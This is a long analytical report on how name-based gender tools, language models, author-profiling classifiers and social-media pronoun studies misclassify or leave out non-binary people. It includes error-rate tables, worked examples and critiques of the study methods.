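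A mistake in a hidden gender label can also become visible when software uses the label to choose pronouns. In a 2024 survey of LGBTQ+ young people in the United States, reported in The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025), 32% of trans and non-binary respondents used only he/him or only she/her, and 68% used they/them or some other choice or combination. A program that converted "male" into "he" and "female" into "she" would leave out at least some of the pronouns of most of these respondents, even if it always chose the better of its two options.

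The argument about paper cuts remains plausible, but the surveys can't test it. "Daily" is the highest category in the Canadian table, so it includes both people who are misgendered once a day and those who are misgendered 20 times. The data can't show whether an extra mistake by a machine matters more to someone whom people already misgender often, or whether that person would hardly notice it.

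### Evidence from neighbouring technologies

Some recent studies examine products other than gender classifiers that non-binary people use. Speech devices are a useful comparison because people who can't rely on their own voice may depend on them all day. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports survey results for eight non-binary users separately from those for 28 men and 17 women. Commercial voice libraries sort voices into male and female, so some non-binary users settle for one of those. Others choose a child's voice because it sounds more neutral. One of them said people gave them "a hard time" for it.

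This is a documented cost of a product with two categories, but here the user chooses the voice, rather than a program guessing their gender. Opinions differed here too, and one user said they would quite like their voices to confuse people about their gender.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants read ChatGPT's answers to prompts about a non-binary person, a woman, a man and a "person". Participants who were not cisgender often found the portrayals of non-binary people condescending or stereotypical. The word "person" avoids a wrong label, but non-binary participants disagreed about the prompts that used it. Some liked the neutrality, while others thought it left them out.

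QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) makes a broader complaint, that chatbots reduce the community's diversity to a "neutral middle". That complaint is about how models describe groups, whereas a classifier can harm a particular person by recording something false about them.

That voice classifiers cause harm is still an inference. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech technology, 12 of them about recognising gender from speech. It argues that systems trained without trans and non-binary speakers are liable to cause "persistent and predictable harm" once in use. The errors are predictable, but how much harm they do depends on how the label is used.

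### Distress, advertising, access and exposure

The possible effects of a machine's label have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Effect | Documented | Feared by trans interviewees | Inferred or imagined by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Most non-binary people in a large survey are upset when other people misgender them; reactions to a machine are poorly measured | Exhaustion, humiliation, a feeling of exclusion | Lasting harm from voice classifiers |
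| Wrong advertising | Twitter used inferred gender to target adverts, and some users' labels were wrong | "Gendered marketing" | A clothing site sends a trans woman to the men's section |
| Denied access | A person removed a trans woman from the Giggle app after its software had admitted her | Face scanners at the doors of public toilets | A ticket machine refuses a trans woman a discount for women |
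| Exposure as trans | An office website's gender options gave a non-binary employee a revealing profile picture, without a classifier | Loss of work, violence, tracking, a government register | A program's label conflicts with someone's documents |

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues did not record which adverts people saw, so their survey can't show that a wrong label changed those adverts. They note that advertising tolerates classification errors well. An advertiser loses little if a small share of an audience is mislabelled, so Twitter has little reason to correct the label. Twitter also used inferred gender to suggest accounts and rank posts, so the label could affect more than adverts. Users could change the label, but had to turn off personalisation to avoid the inference altogether.

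Berlin has offered a discounted ticket for women, and Quaresmini and Zanotti imagine a ticket machine that grants the discount based on the buyer's face. If the machine labelled a trans woman male, she would lose the discount, and most people who regard her as a woman would call that discrimination. In Robin's case, as with a women's app, someone would first have to decide whether non-binary people qualify.

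Interviewees described their fear of exposure most vividly. One technologist worried that people could lose their jobs or physical safety if they were outed. A trans woman feared that a government could combine the technology with a register to keep trans people out of public employment. A trans man pointed out that people already accuse trans people of "catfishing" (luring someone into a relationship with a false identity) and feared that a classifier might flag them as frauds.

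These fears concern how people might use the software. A label of "male" or "female" can reveal that someone is trans only when it is compared with another record, such as a passport, and the interviews include no case of this.

Avoiding exposure can also increase misgendering. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a dilemma from *Interactions between blending and identity concealment*, which studied only non-binary people. Those who are open about their gender may face a greater risk of victimisation, while those who blend in may suffer because others don't see who they are. In the Canadian survey, 84% of those who said they always had to use a different name or pronoun in some settings reported daily misgendering, compared with 24% of those who never had to. A classifier that labels Robin "female" may keep their gender private at work but also add to the misgendering. Whether Robin would accept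 that probably depends on the workplace.

### Isolating the machine's contribution

Studies of how non-binary people experience technology are usually small. *MisgenderMender* (2024) surveyed 33 gender-diverse American adults about software to prevent misgendering, and cites similar studies with 19 and 35 participants. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), another study of speech devices, had three participants, who answered the same questions twice, a week apart. Small studies can reveal problems that researchers hadn't thought of, but they can't be used to estimate how common those problems are. The Canadian survey is large enough for that, but it had no questions about machines.

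An experiment could separate the effect of being misgendered by a machine from other influences in a person's life. Researchers could show every participant the same kind of wrong label and tell them, at random, that it came from either a stranger or a program. To test the argument about correction, they could let half of each group change the label. For non-binary participants, it would be more useful to compare a gender label with no label, a choice many developers also face.

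By a standard calculation, a study would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the difference in anxiety between daily and less frequent misgendering. An immediate reaction to a label might be much stronger, in which case a few dozen people in each group could be enough.

Jacobsen and colleagues recommend diary studies, which would also suit this question. Non-binary volunteers could note each time a person or a machine misgendered them over several weeks, and how they felt that evening. The diaries would show how often machines misgender people in ordinary life, without researchers having to misgender anyone deliberately, but they would miss any labels that participants never saw.

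## Guessing gender from names and text

A researcher or company with a long list of names and no record of gender runs the list through a program that guesses each person's gender from their name. The labels go straight into a table, and many of the people labeled never find out.

### How a name becomes a label

A name tool needs a reference list, such as a set of birth records, that pairs first names with genders. For each name it counts the women, w, and the men, m, and estimates the share of bearers who are women:

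s = w / (w + m)

The user then picks a threshold, t, of at least 0.5. The tool returns "female" if s is at least t, "male" if 1 − s is at least t, and "unknown" otherwise.

Suppose the reference list contains 600 women and 400 men with the invented name Jorin, so s = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the tool returns "unknown" for everyone called Jorin, while with a threshold of 0.5 it returns "female" for all of them and is wrong about the 400 men. Another invented name, Meldina, belongs to 970 women and 30 men, so s = 0.97 and the tool returns "female" at either threshold.

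The tool labels a non-binary person named Jorin "unknown" at a threshold of 0.8 and "female" at 0.5. It labels a non-binary person named Meldina "female" at both thresholds. To avoid misgendering Meldina, the user would have to raise the threshold above 0.97, and the tool would then also give no answer for the 970 women with that name. The threshold separates names used mostly by one gender from more mixed names, and non-binary people can have either kind.

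Better counts would not change this. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, point out that American federal birth statistics contain no non-binary babies, so a list built from them counts every non-binary adult as female or male. Even if a list recorded 5 of the 1,000 Jorins as non-binary, their share would be 0.005. A tool that returns the most common gender for a name would return "non-binary" only if non-binary people with that name outnumbered both the women and the men.

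### Misclassified or missing

Strauss, Borges and colleagues (2020), most of whom are non-binary space scientists, write in *Nonbinary Systems* that researchers studying gender in planetary science either misclassify non-binary people as women or men, or consider them "uncategorizable" and discard them. When the gender of a name is unclear, some researchers search for a photo or an article that uses the person's pronouns, but most delete the record.

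Guessing gender from names can hide a pay gap affecting non-binary people. In a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, 50 are non-binary. The tool counts 35 of them as women or men because their names clear the threshold. It labels the other 15 "unknown", and the analyst deletes them along with everyone else whose name was unclear. If the company pays non-binary staff 10% less than colleagues in the same jobs, the 35 lower salaries slightly reduce the averages for women and men, while the other 15 salaries are left out. The final table has rows only for women and men, adding up to 100%, so nobody could use it to find the pay gap.

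A firm that labels every applicant as a woman or a man could reject every non-binary applicant and still report equal success rates for women and men. A study of authorship that used the same labels would have no count of non-binary authors to compare with their share of the field.

Some researchers acknowledge leaving out non-binary people, and a common reason they give is "lack of statistical significance". Strauss and colleagues call this reason incorrect, citing surveys in which between 0.5% and 13% of space scientists identified as non-binary. The 13% comes from one conference's feedback form. Surveys of a NASA centre's workforce and of a professional society gave 0.5% to 1.1%, which is probably closer to the share in the field as a whole.

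The disclaimer also misuses the term "significance", which describes the result of a comparison rather than a group of people. A study can report how many non-binary people it found without running a significance test.

Mihaljević, Tullney and colleagues (2019), in *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora*, criticise a method that some of them had used to infer the gender of about 150,000 mathematicians from their names. That earlier research found that women left the profession at a higher rate. They write that such studies treat the exclusion of non-binary authors as statistically "bearable" and rarely discuss it. They conclude that research on publications can include all genders only if authors state their own gender and nobody infers it from names or photographs.

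They also explain why it is hard to ask researchers their gender. They considered emailing a sample of authors, but many papers list an address only for the head of the research group, only some people would reply, and the legal position was unclear. Every new study would also have to repeat the emailing. A permanent website where researchers could register their gender would need an organisation to run it and would take years to catch on.

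*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, written a year earlier by two of the researchers, described automated inference as "unavoidable" in large studies of historical data. That argument is strongest for authors who have died and weaker for job applicants or employees, because an organisation can ask them their gender.

### Unequal errors

Lockhart and colleagues measured how often tools that guess gender from names contradict people's own account of their gender. They emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took the survey. It offered "man", "woman", "non-binary" and a space for self-description, with a separate question about being transgender. The researchers then ran these people's published names through four tools. The table gives results for the most popular tool, Genderize.io.

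| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender men | 8% |
| All transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% by definition |

The tool was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men. The published counts imply error rates of about 7% and 2%. Non-binary people were 0.8% of the sample but accounted for about a sixth of the errors. (The text of the paper counts 139 of them and one of its charts 150.)

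The 57% error rate for transgender people is misleading on its own, because 92% of those errors concerned people who were also non-binary. For trans men and women alone, the error rate works out to about 10%, though this is based on fewer than 50 people. Their rate may be lower because they can choose a first name that fits their gender, whereas no first name would make the tool answer "non-binary".

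Only 36% of the non-binary respondents described themselves as transgender. At that rate, a population survey that counts non-binary people only if they say they are transgender would miss nearly two-thirds of them.

Errors about non-binary people also affect results for other groups. Non-binary people made up 60% of the people with disabilities whom the tool misgendered, so a study of gender and disability could be very inaccurate even if non-binary people were not its focus.

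Lockhart and colleagues left out every name for which a tool returned "unknown", so their figures measure misclassification but not how many non-binary people a typical study would delete from its data. When they repeated the analysis with a threshold of 99%, large differences between groups remained.

Chinese names are hard to classify by gender partly because writing them in the Latin alphabet can remove information. A masculine name and a feminine name with different Chinese characters can both appear as "Zhang Wei" in an English-language journal, and a larger reference list can't restore the difference.

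The researchers propose five principles:

- Sometimes refuse to infer gender at all. Scholars seldom guess sexuality or disability from names, however useful the data would be.
- Use names to study how others perceive people, such as whether editors treat authors with feminine names differently, and not to study identity.
- Build the tool for the specific population, with the help of people who know its naming customs.
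- Restrict the analysis to groups for which the tool is accurate.
- Report only totals, and check them against a survey of the people concerned.

The fourth principle is hard to reconcile with the aim of counting everyone. It implies that a two-label tool should never be used on non-binary people, but nobody can remove them from a list of names without first knowing who they are.

### When totals for women and men survive the errors

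Researchers who study women's careers can reply that they need accurate totals rather than an accurate label for each person. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* takes this position, using names to describe whole research communities and stating that names do not reveal anyone's gender identity.

The survey of social scientists gives this reply some support. By a rough calculation, Genderize.io labelled about 490 women as men and about 200 men as women. These errors partly cancel, so the tool would estimate that women make up 39.8% of the women and men in the sample, when the true figure is 41.4%.

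Adding up shares instead of labels can estimate the number of women more accurately. If 60% of the Jorins on a reference list are women, a threshold of 0.5 counts 1,000 Jorins as 1,000 women, while adding 0.6 for each person gives 600. But the second total is right only if those 1,000 people resemble the Jorins on the list. Lockhart and colleagues note that women make up 83% of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. If the reference list has as many women as men overall, Bayes' rule gives a Jorin an 88% chance of being a woman in the sex and gender section and 42% in the mathematical sociology section. A tool that uses 0.6 for both would make the sections look more alike than they are.

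Comparing how much women and men earn, or how often others cite them, is harder than counting them. Suppose that 90% of the people a tool labels "female" are women, 95% of those it labels "male" are men, and the errors have nothing to do with pay. Each group then includes some members of the other, and the measured gap shrinks:

measured gap = (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) × true gap

A true gap of $10,000 would appear as $8,500. A researcher who knows the two percentages can correct for this. But the correction fails if errors are more common among, say, highly paid women, and the measured gap may then be too large or too small.

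Deleting unclear names also risks removing mostly people of one gender. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, human annotators labelled 17 names that a tool had left without a gender, 14 as male and 3 as female. If the annotators were right, deleting those names would remove mostly men.

Missing labels can distort results much more when the reason they are missing is related to what the researcher wants to measure. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) demonstrated this for race, using North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters in the main comparison, and the Black voters it labelled "Unknown" were disproportionately older. An analyst who used only its labels would have found that white voters were about ten years older than Black voters on average, when the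 true gap was 4.3 years. Pipal and colleagues did not run this test for gender, but the same could happen wherever unclear names are more common in one age group or country.

A higher threshold makes such deletions more frequent. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners. The best, NamSor, mislabelled 4.8% of them when it labelled everyone. Accepting only answers with at least 90% confidence reduced the error rate among the remaining names to 1.1%, but left about 21% of the runners without a label. The test set deliberately included only runners listed as female or male, so the study could not measure how a stricter threshold affects non-binary runners.

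Totals for women and men are most trustworthy when the reference list of names resembles the people under study, few names are unclear, and the researcher has checked the tool on a sample of people who stated their gender. If that sample also includes non-binary people, the researcher can at least estimate how many of them the tool misclassifies or leaves out.

### Language models and "neutral" names

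Language models can guess gender from a name without an explicit reference list, but they too must either label a name or leave it unlabelled. Pipal and colleagues gave three models 10,000 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, deliberately including many used by both women and men. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.6%. When they gave a gender, it was the name's more common one 85.1% and 87.7% of the time, respectively, compared with 70.4% for Genderize.io, which labelled far more names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, the two scored the same. Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping hard names, much as a tool with a high threshold does.

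The label "unknown" at least avoids a wrong label. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) went further and asked models to choose between "male", "female" and "neutral". It used first names from birth records in the United States, France and the Canadian province of Alberta, and counted a name as neutral in a given year if at least 10% of the babies given the name were girls and at least 10% were boys. Jorin would be neutral by this rule, and Meldina would be female. The table shows how often each model gave the expected label for American names.

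| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6% | 96.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 13.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.6% | 85.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 99.7% |
| BERT, trained on labelled names | 84.5% | 89.3% | 90.6% |

Most of the general-purpose models labeled neutral names as male or female. Llama 2 made the opposite mistake and labeled nearly every name neutral. BERT, an older and much smaller model, did well on all three labels because it had been trained on examples of each.

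But nearly everyone with a neutral name is a woman or a man, and a non-binary person named Meldina would still be labelled "female", which the test would count as correct. Neutral names were also rare in the Alberta records before 2000 and became more common after 2010, so a study that deleted them would lose a disproportionate number of young people, and non-binary people tend to be young.

### Inferring identity from pronouns

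Pronouns are often a better clue than names, because people can tell others which ones to use. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) introduced a test that states a person's pronouns and asks a model to fill in a missing one. A typical item reads "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence about Aamari with a pronoun left out. Models at the time averaged 75.9% accuracy for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns.

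Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test on five newer models and added a reverse test. In the reverse test, a model reads a short text such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and must say whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. Many of the 19,800 items pair a pronoun with a name that suggests a different gender.

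| Model | Fills in "they" | Fills in "xe" | Infers "non-binary", all names | Infers "non-binary", male names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 96.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 99.1% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.2% | 71.5% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.0% | 46.5% | 89.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 64.4% | 55.7% | 87.8% | 65.7% |

The best models made few errors on either task. DeepSeek-V3's poor results in the first two columns probably reflect trouble with the question format, since it also scored only 21.0% on "he" and improved sharply after seeing a few solved examples. In the second test, the three weaker models often based their answer on a masculine name rather than the pronoun. Claude made a similar error with "he", answering "male" only 41.7% of the time when the person had a feminine name.

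The second test has three labels, but its answer key assigns them by pronoun alone. "He" is always labelled male, "she" female, and a neopronoun non-binary. Robin is non-binary and uses both "they" and "she". If a text about Robin used "she", the correct answer would be "female". GPT-4o's score of 99.9% therefore means it applied the researchers' rule almost perfectly, not that it identified 99.9% of non-binary people. The published results also don't give a separate score for "they" in this test, although far more people use it than "xe".

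Models do much worse when a text contains no explicit statement to follow. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models in German, where nouns and articles also show gender. The models nearly always chose the matching pronoun when a sentence referred to a vet with a masculine or feminine noun, but when it used one of two gender-neutral noun forms, they almost never chose a neopronoun such as "xier" unless an earlier sentence had used it for the same person. Even then, adding a sentence about someone else with different pronouns caused many errors, while human annotators made none on a sample of the same items.

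*Gender trouble in language models*, an audit from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that models predicting someone's gender mostly choose "man" or "woman" and rarely "nonbinary". Some rated "nonbinary" as a less likely description of a person than "windscreen".

In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the everyday task of rewriting a text in another style. When the original used "he" or "she", GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When the original used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered one. In one example, a message about a Mrs. Thompson referred to her only as "they". GPT-4o kept "they" inside a quotation but wrote "she" everywhere else. A reader of the new version could not tell that the original had avoided "she".

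All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Guessing who wrote a text

Author profiling means inferring a writer's age, gender or other traits from the way they write. The two gender labels come from the training data, where developers take each writer's gender from a source such as a two-option profile field or a tool that guesses gender from names.

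Suppose the developer labels 10,000 blog posts by running the authors' first names through a tool with a threshold of 0.8. The developer puts posts by a non-binary Meldina in the "female" pile and discards posts by a non-binary Jorin. The finished program labels every new post "female" or "male", including any by Robin, depending on which pile it resembles more. The name tool's errors have become part of the text classifier's ground truth, where a later user can't see them.

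Language models sometimes guess an author's gender without being asked. Kotek and colleagues gave GPT-4o a first-person account by a hunter who had strayed onto protected land and argued with a park warden, and asked it to rewrite the account as journalism. The hunter never mentioned their gender, but the model wrote that a local hunter had "found himself" in a confrontation.

The researchers attribute the "himself" to a stereotype about hunting. They give only a couple of such examples, and unplanned problems of this and similar kinds affected 2.2% of their data in total, so the habit may be uncommon. They don't report the writer's gender, so the guess may have been right. But it was based on the subject of the story, so a woman or a non-binary person who sent in the same account would probably have been called "himself" too.

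## How non-binary people present themselves online

Names and writing style are weak evidence of a person's gender, but many people state it themselves in a social media profile. Twitter (now X) gives each user a "bio" of up to 160 characters, where they can describe themselves. Some people use a word such as "nonbinary" or "enby" (from the initials NB), and others list pronouns, such as they/she. Instagram and LinkedIn added a separate field for pronouns in 2021. Twitter still had no such field in mid-2022, according to *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence* (Tucker and Jones, 2023), so researchers have to search the text of bios. The words they search for determine which non-binary people they find.

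### Searching for identity words

Webster (2018), in *I Wanna Be a Toy*, collected bios from the followers of gender-variant "micro-celebrities", people who had become well known mainly through social media. Webster kept public profiles that contained a word for the user's own gender, and counted users as non-binary if they used terms such as "non-binary", "nb", "enby" or "agender". Of the 2,565 people, 526 were non-binary. Webster compared their vocabulary with that of transfeminine, transmasculine, transsexual and transvestite users. Of the five groups, non-binary users described themselves in sexual terms the least.

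The result applies to followers of a few people Webster knew of from using Twitter. It compares non-binary people only with other gender-variant groups, not with Twitter users in general. Short search terms can also cause errors, since "nb" also stands for New Brunswick.

Thelwall, Thelwall and Fairclough (2021), in *Male, Female, and Nonbinary Differences in UK Twitter Self-descriptions*, compared the 2020 profiles of 409,487 female, male and non-binary users in the UK. They checked individual words for statistically significant differences between the groups rather than testing ideas chosen in advance. They found 1,474 differences and sorted the words into themes. Non-binary users mentioned sexuality more than the others did. Women more often mentioned qualifications, relationships, pets and illnesses, while men more often mentioned politics and sports teams. When users described their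 own character, "witch" was typical of non-binary people, "feisty" of women and "legend" of men.

Webster's finding is compatible with this one because the two studies measured different things. Webster treated a focus on bodies or sexual behaviour as more sexualising than a label for sexual identity. A non-binary person who writes "bisexual" and nothing else about their sexuality would fit both findings.

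Thelwall and colleagues warn that their method probably under-reports what is distinctive about non-binary users. Small numbers alone would have that effect, because real differences are harder to detect in a small group. Suppose that 1% of women and 2% of non-binary people use a certain word. In a sample of 500 non-binary people, about 10 would use it, compared with 5 at the women's rate, and that gap could easily be chance. In a sample of 50,000, about 1,000 would use it, compared with 500 at the women's rate, and that gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

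A larger problem is that many non-binary people do not put an identity word in their bio. When the Gender Census (2021) asked 5,411 people in the UK which words described them, 65.2% ticked "nonbinary" and 33.7% "enby". But Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández found the word "nonbinary" only 112 times in 1,980 American bios that listed a pronoun such as "they" or "xe" (*Nonbinary pronouns in X (Twitter) bios*). Some of those 1,980 users may not be non-binary, but the gap is so wide that searching for identity words probably misses most people who list such pronouns.

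### Searching for pronouns

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What are Your Pronouns?*, used a collection of more than two billion tweets about COVID-19, posted between January 2020 and November 2021. They looked for users who listed at least two pronouns separated by a slash or comma, or the phrase "any pronouns". They classed users who listed only "she" forms as women and users who listed only "he" forms as men. They put everyone else who listed pronouns in the non-binary category, including people who listed "they", "xe" or "ze", mixed sets, or changed from one set to another during the study.

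Tucker and Jones took accounts from a random 1% of all public tweets and kept those with a location in the United States. They counted five exact pronoun lists: she/her, he/him, they/them, she/they and he/they. They treated she/they and they/she as different because the order may matter to the people who choose it, but they/she was too rare to be one of the five.

Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, returned to the pandemic tweets and found 2,066,165 users with pronouns in their profiles. They turned each list into five digits, one for each set of pronouns, in the order she, he, they, xe, ze. A digit is 1 if the user lists that set and 0 if not. Robin's code is:

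| | she | he | they | xe | ze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| they/she | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who lists only she/her is coded as 10000, and someone who lists he, they and xe is coded as 01110. Five digits allow 31 combinations, not counting 00000, so the code keeps far more detail than a choice between "man", "woman" and "non-binary". Later researchers can also regroup the users without going back to the bios. The code loses the order of the pronouns, so they/she and she/they are both 10100.

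The next table shows how the different rules would treat four invented profiles.

| Profile | Jiang and colleagues | Tucker and Jones | Dorn and colleagues | Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández | Webster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin: "they/she" | Non-binary | Not one of the five lists | 10100 | In the sample | Not in the sample |
| A non-binary person: "she/her, nonbinary" | Woman | she/her | 10000 | Not in the sample | Non-binary |
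| A woman happy with either pronoun: "she/they" | Non-binary | she/they | 10100 | In the sample | Not in the sample |
| A trans man who changed "she/her" to "he/him" | Non-binary, if he changed it during the study | he/him | 10000 or 01000, depending on the date of his first tweet in the data | Not in the sample | Not in the sample |

The middle two rows show that pronouns can mislead in both directions, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are rigid. The trans man's case is a different kind of error, because the rule classifies him as non-binary even though his bio only ever contained "she" or "he". None of these teams asked users how they identify, so nobody can calculate the rules' error rates.

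### Which pronouns people list

Pronoun lists spread quickly and then seem to have levelled off. Jiang and colleagues found that users with pronouns in their profiles wrote 2.86% of the pandemic tweets in 2020 and 3.82% in 2021. Tucker and Jones, whose data begin in 2015, found that all five of their lists became many times more common, with a slight decline after 2021.

In the first half of 2022, out of every 10,000 active American Twitter accounts, about 224 had she/her in the bio, 158 he/him, 37 they/them, 30 she/they and 18 he/they. (Tucker and Jones write that she/her was roughly three times as common as he/him, but these figures give a ratio of 1.4.) The three pronoun lists with "they" add up to 0.85% of accounts, nearly three times Herman and Flores's estimate that 0.3% of American adults are non-binary. The comparison is loose, since Twitter accounts are not a random sample of adults,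 some people who list she/they are women or men, and the 0.3% estimate includes only people who also call themselves transgender.

Most people who list "they" also list another pronoun. Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández call such a combination "rolling pronouns", and found one in 65.3% of their 1,980 bios. Nearly all of these 1,293 users (1,254) included "he", "she" or both. The share is similar in the pandemic data, where 66% of users in the six largest groups that list "they" also list another pronoun. The two teams found their accounts in different ways, which makes the agreement more convincing.

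Robin is unusual in putting "they" first. Of the 1,254 users who combined "he" or "she" with another pronoun, 988 began with "he" or "she". Tucker and Jones likewise found she/they five times as often as they/she. A program that kept only the first pronoun in each bio would therefore record most of these users as "he" or "she", much as Facebook's database once converted custom genders back into two categories.

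It is less clear why people combine pronouns. Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández tentatively suggest that some are in a transitional phase, but they looked at each bio only once, so they could not see whether the pronouns later changed. Others may be comfortable with all the pronouns they list. Readers also can't tell from a list of pronouns whether to alternate between them or pick one. The Gender Census tried to ask about this in 2024 but gave up because the answers varied too much. Some respondents in 2025 wanted "mirror" pronouns, meaning that each speaker should refer to them with the speaker's own pronouns.

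Neopronouns are rare in bios. Only 21 of the 1,980 users listed one first or on its own, and "xe" appeared anywhere in just 20 bios. Tucker and Jones found no list of neopronouns that reliably appeared in more than one in 10,000 bios. Neopronouns appear much more common in the Gender Census.

| | Gender Census 2025 (43,096 responses) | American X bios with a non-binary pronoun (1,980) |
|---|---|---|
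| they | 75.0% | about 98% |
| it | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| xe | 8.8% | 1.0% |

Part of the gap comes from the Gender Census question, which asked people to imagine that everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn, and then to tick as many as they liked. In a bio, people have limited space and are asking real strangers to use their pronouns, so someone who would enjoy "xe" may not think it worth explaining. The survey's respondents were also volunteers, and three-quarters were 30 or younger.

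The high figure for "they" in the bios is partly circular, because Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández searched for bios that contained "they" or a neopronoun. A non-binary person who lists only he/him, or no pronouns, would not be among the 1,980. In the Gender Census, which suggests how many people such a search could miss, a quarter of respondents did not choose "they", and 14.4% ticked an option for avoiding pronouns or using their name instead.

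Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández also tested whether local politics matters. They compared 1,012 accounts in New York with 968 in six cities they considered conservative, such as Fort Worth and Oklahoma City. They found almost identical shares of rolling pronouns (65.0% and 65.6%) and concluded that there was no substantial difference. However, 51.7% of the New Yorkers put "they" first, against 46.3% in the other cities, which fits that conclusion less well. By a rough calculation, random samples of this size would show a gap that large only about 2% of the time if the places were really alike.

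These samples were not random, though. The researchers could not download all 12,282 matching accounts that the search tool, Followerwonk, found, so they sorted the results by measures such as account age and took accounts from the sorted lists. A conservative city also has plenty of left-wing residents, and non-binary residents who list their pronouns may well be among them.

Pronoun searches can also pick up jokes. The longest list in the sample contains dozens of words, including "hershey's", "y'all" and "wumbo". Its writer may be a non-binary person having fun or someone making fun of pronoun lists, and the search results don't show which.

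### Similar activity, less attention

Dorn and colleagues studied what people post and how others respond, not just their bios. They randomly chose up to 600 people from each of the eight pronoun groups that had enough members, ending with 4,051 users. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person, about 3.9 million in all.

Dorn and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper that the groups were about equally active. In the 2024 conference version, they reported lower activity among non-binary users, although the sample was the same. The medians in the 2023 version support its more cautious wording. The he/they group had the highest median, at 5,676 tweets, and the they/xe group had the lowest, at 4,553. Both are non-binary groups, so the highest and lowest medians don't separate non-binary users from the rest. The differences were also modest in Tucker and Jones's larger sample,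 where the median was 11,474 tweets for they/them, 11,936 for he/him and 13,647 for she/her.

The groups differ much more clearly in the attention they receive. In the sample of 4,051, the typical he/him user averaged 2.5 likes per tweet and the typical he/they/xe user 1.1. Users who listed only "he" or only "she" made up about a quarter of the sample but over three-quarters of its verified users (those whose identity Twitter had confirmed, before it began selling the badge). Tucker and Jones found the same pattern in different data.

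| Pronouns in bio | Mean followers | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| she/her | 1,809 | 1.65% |
| he/him | 1,756 | 1.60% |
| she/they | 1,214 | 0.41% |
| he/they | 997 | 0.46% |
| they/them | 915 | 0.46% |

Neither study shows that other users ignore people because they are non-binary, since neither comparison adjusts for age or occupation. Non-binary people tend to be young, and fewer of them may be journalists, politicians or executives, who attract followers and used to get verified. Mean follower counts also depend heavily on a few famous accounts, although the medians for likes suggest that celebrities don't explain the whole difference.

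### Toxicity scores and dialect bias

Social media companies use software to find abusive posts because there are too many for people to read. Dorn and colleagues scored the tweets in their study with one such program, Detoxify, which rates a text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for language it predicts people would find toxic. The researchers called a tweet highly toxic if it scored above 0.9, and separately checked which tweets contained a word from a list of profanities.

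| Pronouns | Code | Users in the pandemic data | Tweets with profanity | Highly toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 10000 | 1,194,565 | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| he | 01000 | 461,264 | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| she/they | 10100 | 158,025 | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| they | 00100 | 132,374 | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| he/they | 01100 | 77,951 | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| she/he/they | 11100 | 20,882 | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| they/xe | 00110 | 1,312 | 13.9% | 5.1% |
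| he/they/xe | 01110 | 1,015 | 14.2% | 5.9% |

The share of highly toxic tweets rises as group size falls, but the two groups with the lowest toxicity swear the most. The text of both versions puts the highly toxic share below 1% for every group, which contradicts the table, but the conference version confirms the ranking. If a company removed every tweet that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, a typical "she" user would lose 24 tweets in 1,000 and a typical he/they/xe user would lose 59.

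Typical tweets hardly differ, with median scores practically zero for both "he" (0.0009) and he/they/xe (0.0032). The gap comes from a small share of tweets with very high scores. Those in the last row all come from just 377 people, so a few unusual users could noticeably affect the result.

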